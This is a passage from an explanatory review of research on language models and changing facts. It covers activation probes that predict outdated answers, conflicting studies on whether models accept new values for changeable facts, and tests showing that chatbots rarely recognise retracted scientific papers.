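This is one minus the survival probability for a constant hazard rate. For facts with at least one earlier change, the formula's AUROC was 0.71, better than any of the confidence methods, while the probe reached 0.91 on the same questions. For facts with no recorded earlier change, the formula did no better than chance, but the probe still reached 0.78. The activations therefore contain information beyond the average rate of change. They might reflect, for example, how long the current holder had served or news that a departure was likely.

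The researchers also compared pairs of models on facts that changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. Both models received the same prompts, and the one with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the signal depends on what each model has learned as well as on the question. However, each model had its own probe, so part of the difference could come from the probes' different scales.

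Such a signal could help a system decide when to look something up. In a simulation where the system could check only 20% of its answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. The probe doesn't provide the new answer, so the system still needs a reliable source.

Elbadry and colleagues suggest, on less direct evidence, that the models store this information without using it when they answer. Removing one direction related to outdated answers changed none of Llama 2's outputs and fewer than 10% of those of two other models. But the probe used a different direction, so the models may still use the probe's signal.

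Hossain and colleagues had much less success with a probe for the conflicts they studied, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. Their task was different because they wanted to find cases where the model had stored a newer answer but ranked it too low, rather than posts that were likely to have a new holder. A high hazard rate is little help with that, because it doesn't show whether the model ever learned the new name.

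### Do changeable facts give way more easily?

A model that took hazard rates into account would accept a new value more readily for a fact that can change. Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether models do this. The study that introduced the DYNAMICQA question set found that models resist new information more when a fact changes over time, while the study that introduced the MULAN set found that they resist it less. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both studies, confirmed both results, and then applied each study's method to the other's facts.

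DYNAMICQA's method measures how far a passage with an altered answer shifts a model's output. On MULAN's facts, this method supported MULAN's conclusion that changeable facts are easier to override. Llama 2 Chat, for example, adopted the passage's answer for 80% of the changeable facts and 70% of the fixed ones. MULAN's method is to ask a model to imagine that an altered fact is true and then complete a sentence about it. On DYNAMICQA's facts, three of four models accepted the alteration less often when the fact was supposedly changeable. The two papers' disagreement therefore came largely from their different sets of facts.

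DYNAMICQA classified facts by how often Wikipedia editors changed them. Of its 2,495 "temporal" facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, compared with one for static facts, and some concerned things that can't change, such as who directed a film. Many of the edits may have been corrections or rewordings. MULAN chose types of fact that do change over time, so its result is more relevant here.

But that result did not hold across model sizes. The table shows how often three Gemma 3 models adopted the altered answer in MULAN's test:

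| Model size (parameters) | Changeable facts | Fixed facts with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| 4 billion | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| 12 billion | 43.7% | 43.8% |

Only the middle model shows a clear difference, and its memory of changeable facts may have been weaker, which would make them easier to displace without any judgement about hazard rates. The new values in this test were also random substitutes, and answering from an imagined value is different from believing it. Like the prompt experiments on birthplaces and sports teams, this test gives little sign that models consistently take into account whether a fact can change.

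### Retracted papers

A retraction is a correction in which a journal withdraws a paper. It usually removes a reason to believe the paper's claims, though it doesn't always mean they are false, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or missing consent. Retractions are therefore a test of whether a model gives weight to a later, better-informed statement.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 well-known papers that had been retracted or seriously questioned. They asked it 30 times to assess the quality of each paper. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the papers received an average grade between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". They also took 61 claims from retracted papers, excluding papers withdrawn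 only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each claim was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive. One of the false claims, about the earliest known species of cheetah, came from a paper that was based on a forged fossil and retracted in 2012.

The model's cutoff explains little of this, because only three of the 61 retractions came after it. The sample mistakenly included two papers with retraction notices in place of their abstracts, and their average grades were 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4. So the model could respond to a retraction in its prompt, but it didn't bring up the other papers' retractions from memory.

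It might have done so if asked directly. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Thelwall asked three downloadable models whether 161 well-known papers had been retracted. All of the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' data ended, but the models identified only 12% to 18% of them as retracted. They often answered that the title and abstract mentioned no retraction, as though the question were only about that text. When they did report a retraction correctly, they often gave the wrong reasons for it.

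The models had still learned something about retractions. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers, whereas chance agreement would have produced fewer than one. Thelwall suggests that models may forget most retractions, or store them in a form they don't recall when given a paper's title and abstract. Frequency may matter too, since a famous claim can appear in hundreds of articles and its retraction in only a few.

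Products that can search the web have done better, but not reliably. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They requested overviews of each paper's topic and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best: all its answers were correct for eight papers. Three tools made for research did not get all the answers right for any paper, and one of them included retracted papers in its overviews without a warning in eight of 15 cases.

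It is harder to say how much a reader should trust a model that reports a retraction. In Thelwall's study, the models labelled about 15% of the retracted papers as retracted, but only about 0.06% of a large set of valid ones, so that label has a Bayes factor of roughly 260 in favour of a retraction. The opposite answer is very weak evidence that a paper is valid, because the models also gave it for about 85% of the retracted papers. But the valid papers were ordinary articles from a single publisher, while the retracted ones were famous, so the models' answers may partly reflect controversy.

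In another study, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list with 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of his valid papers, but only about 4.5% of papers by other authors called J. Boldt. For Joachim Boldt's papers, a chatbot's report of a retraction therefore has a Bayes factor of less than 3. The chatbots seem to have learned that his work was suspect without learning which papers the journals had withdrawn.
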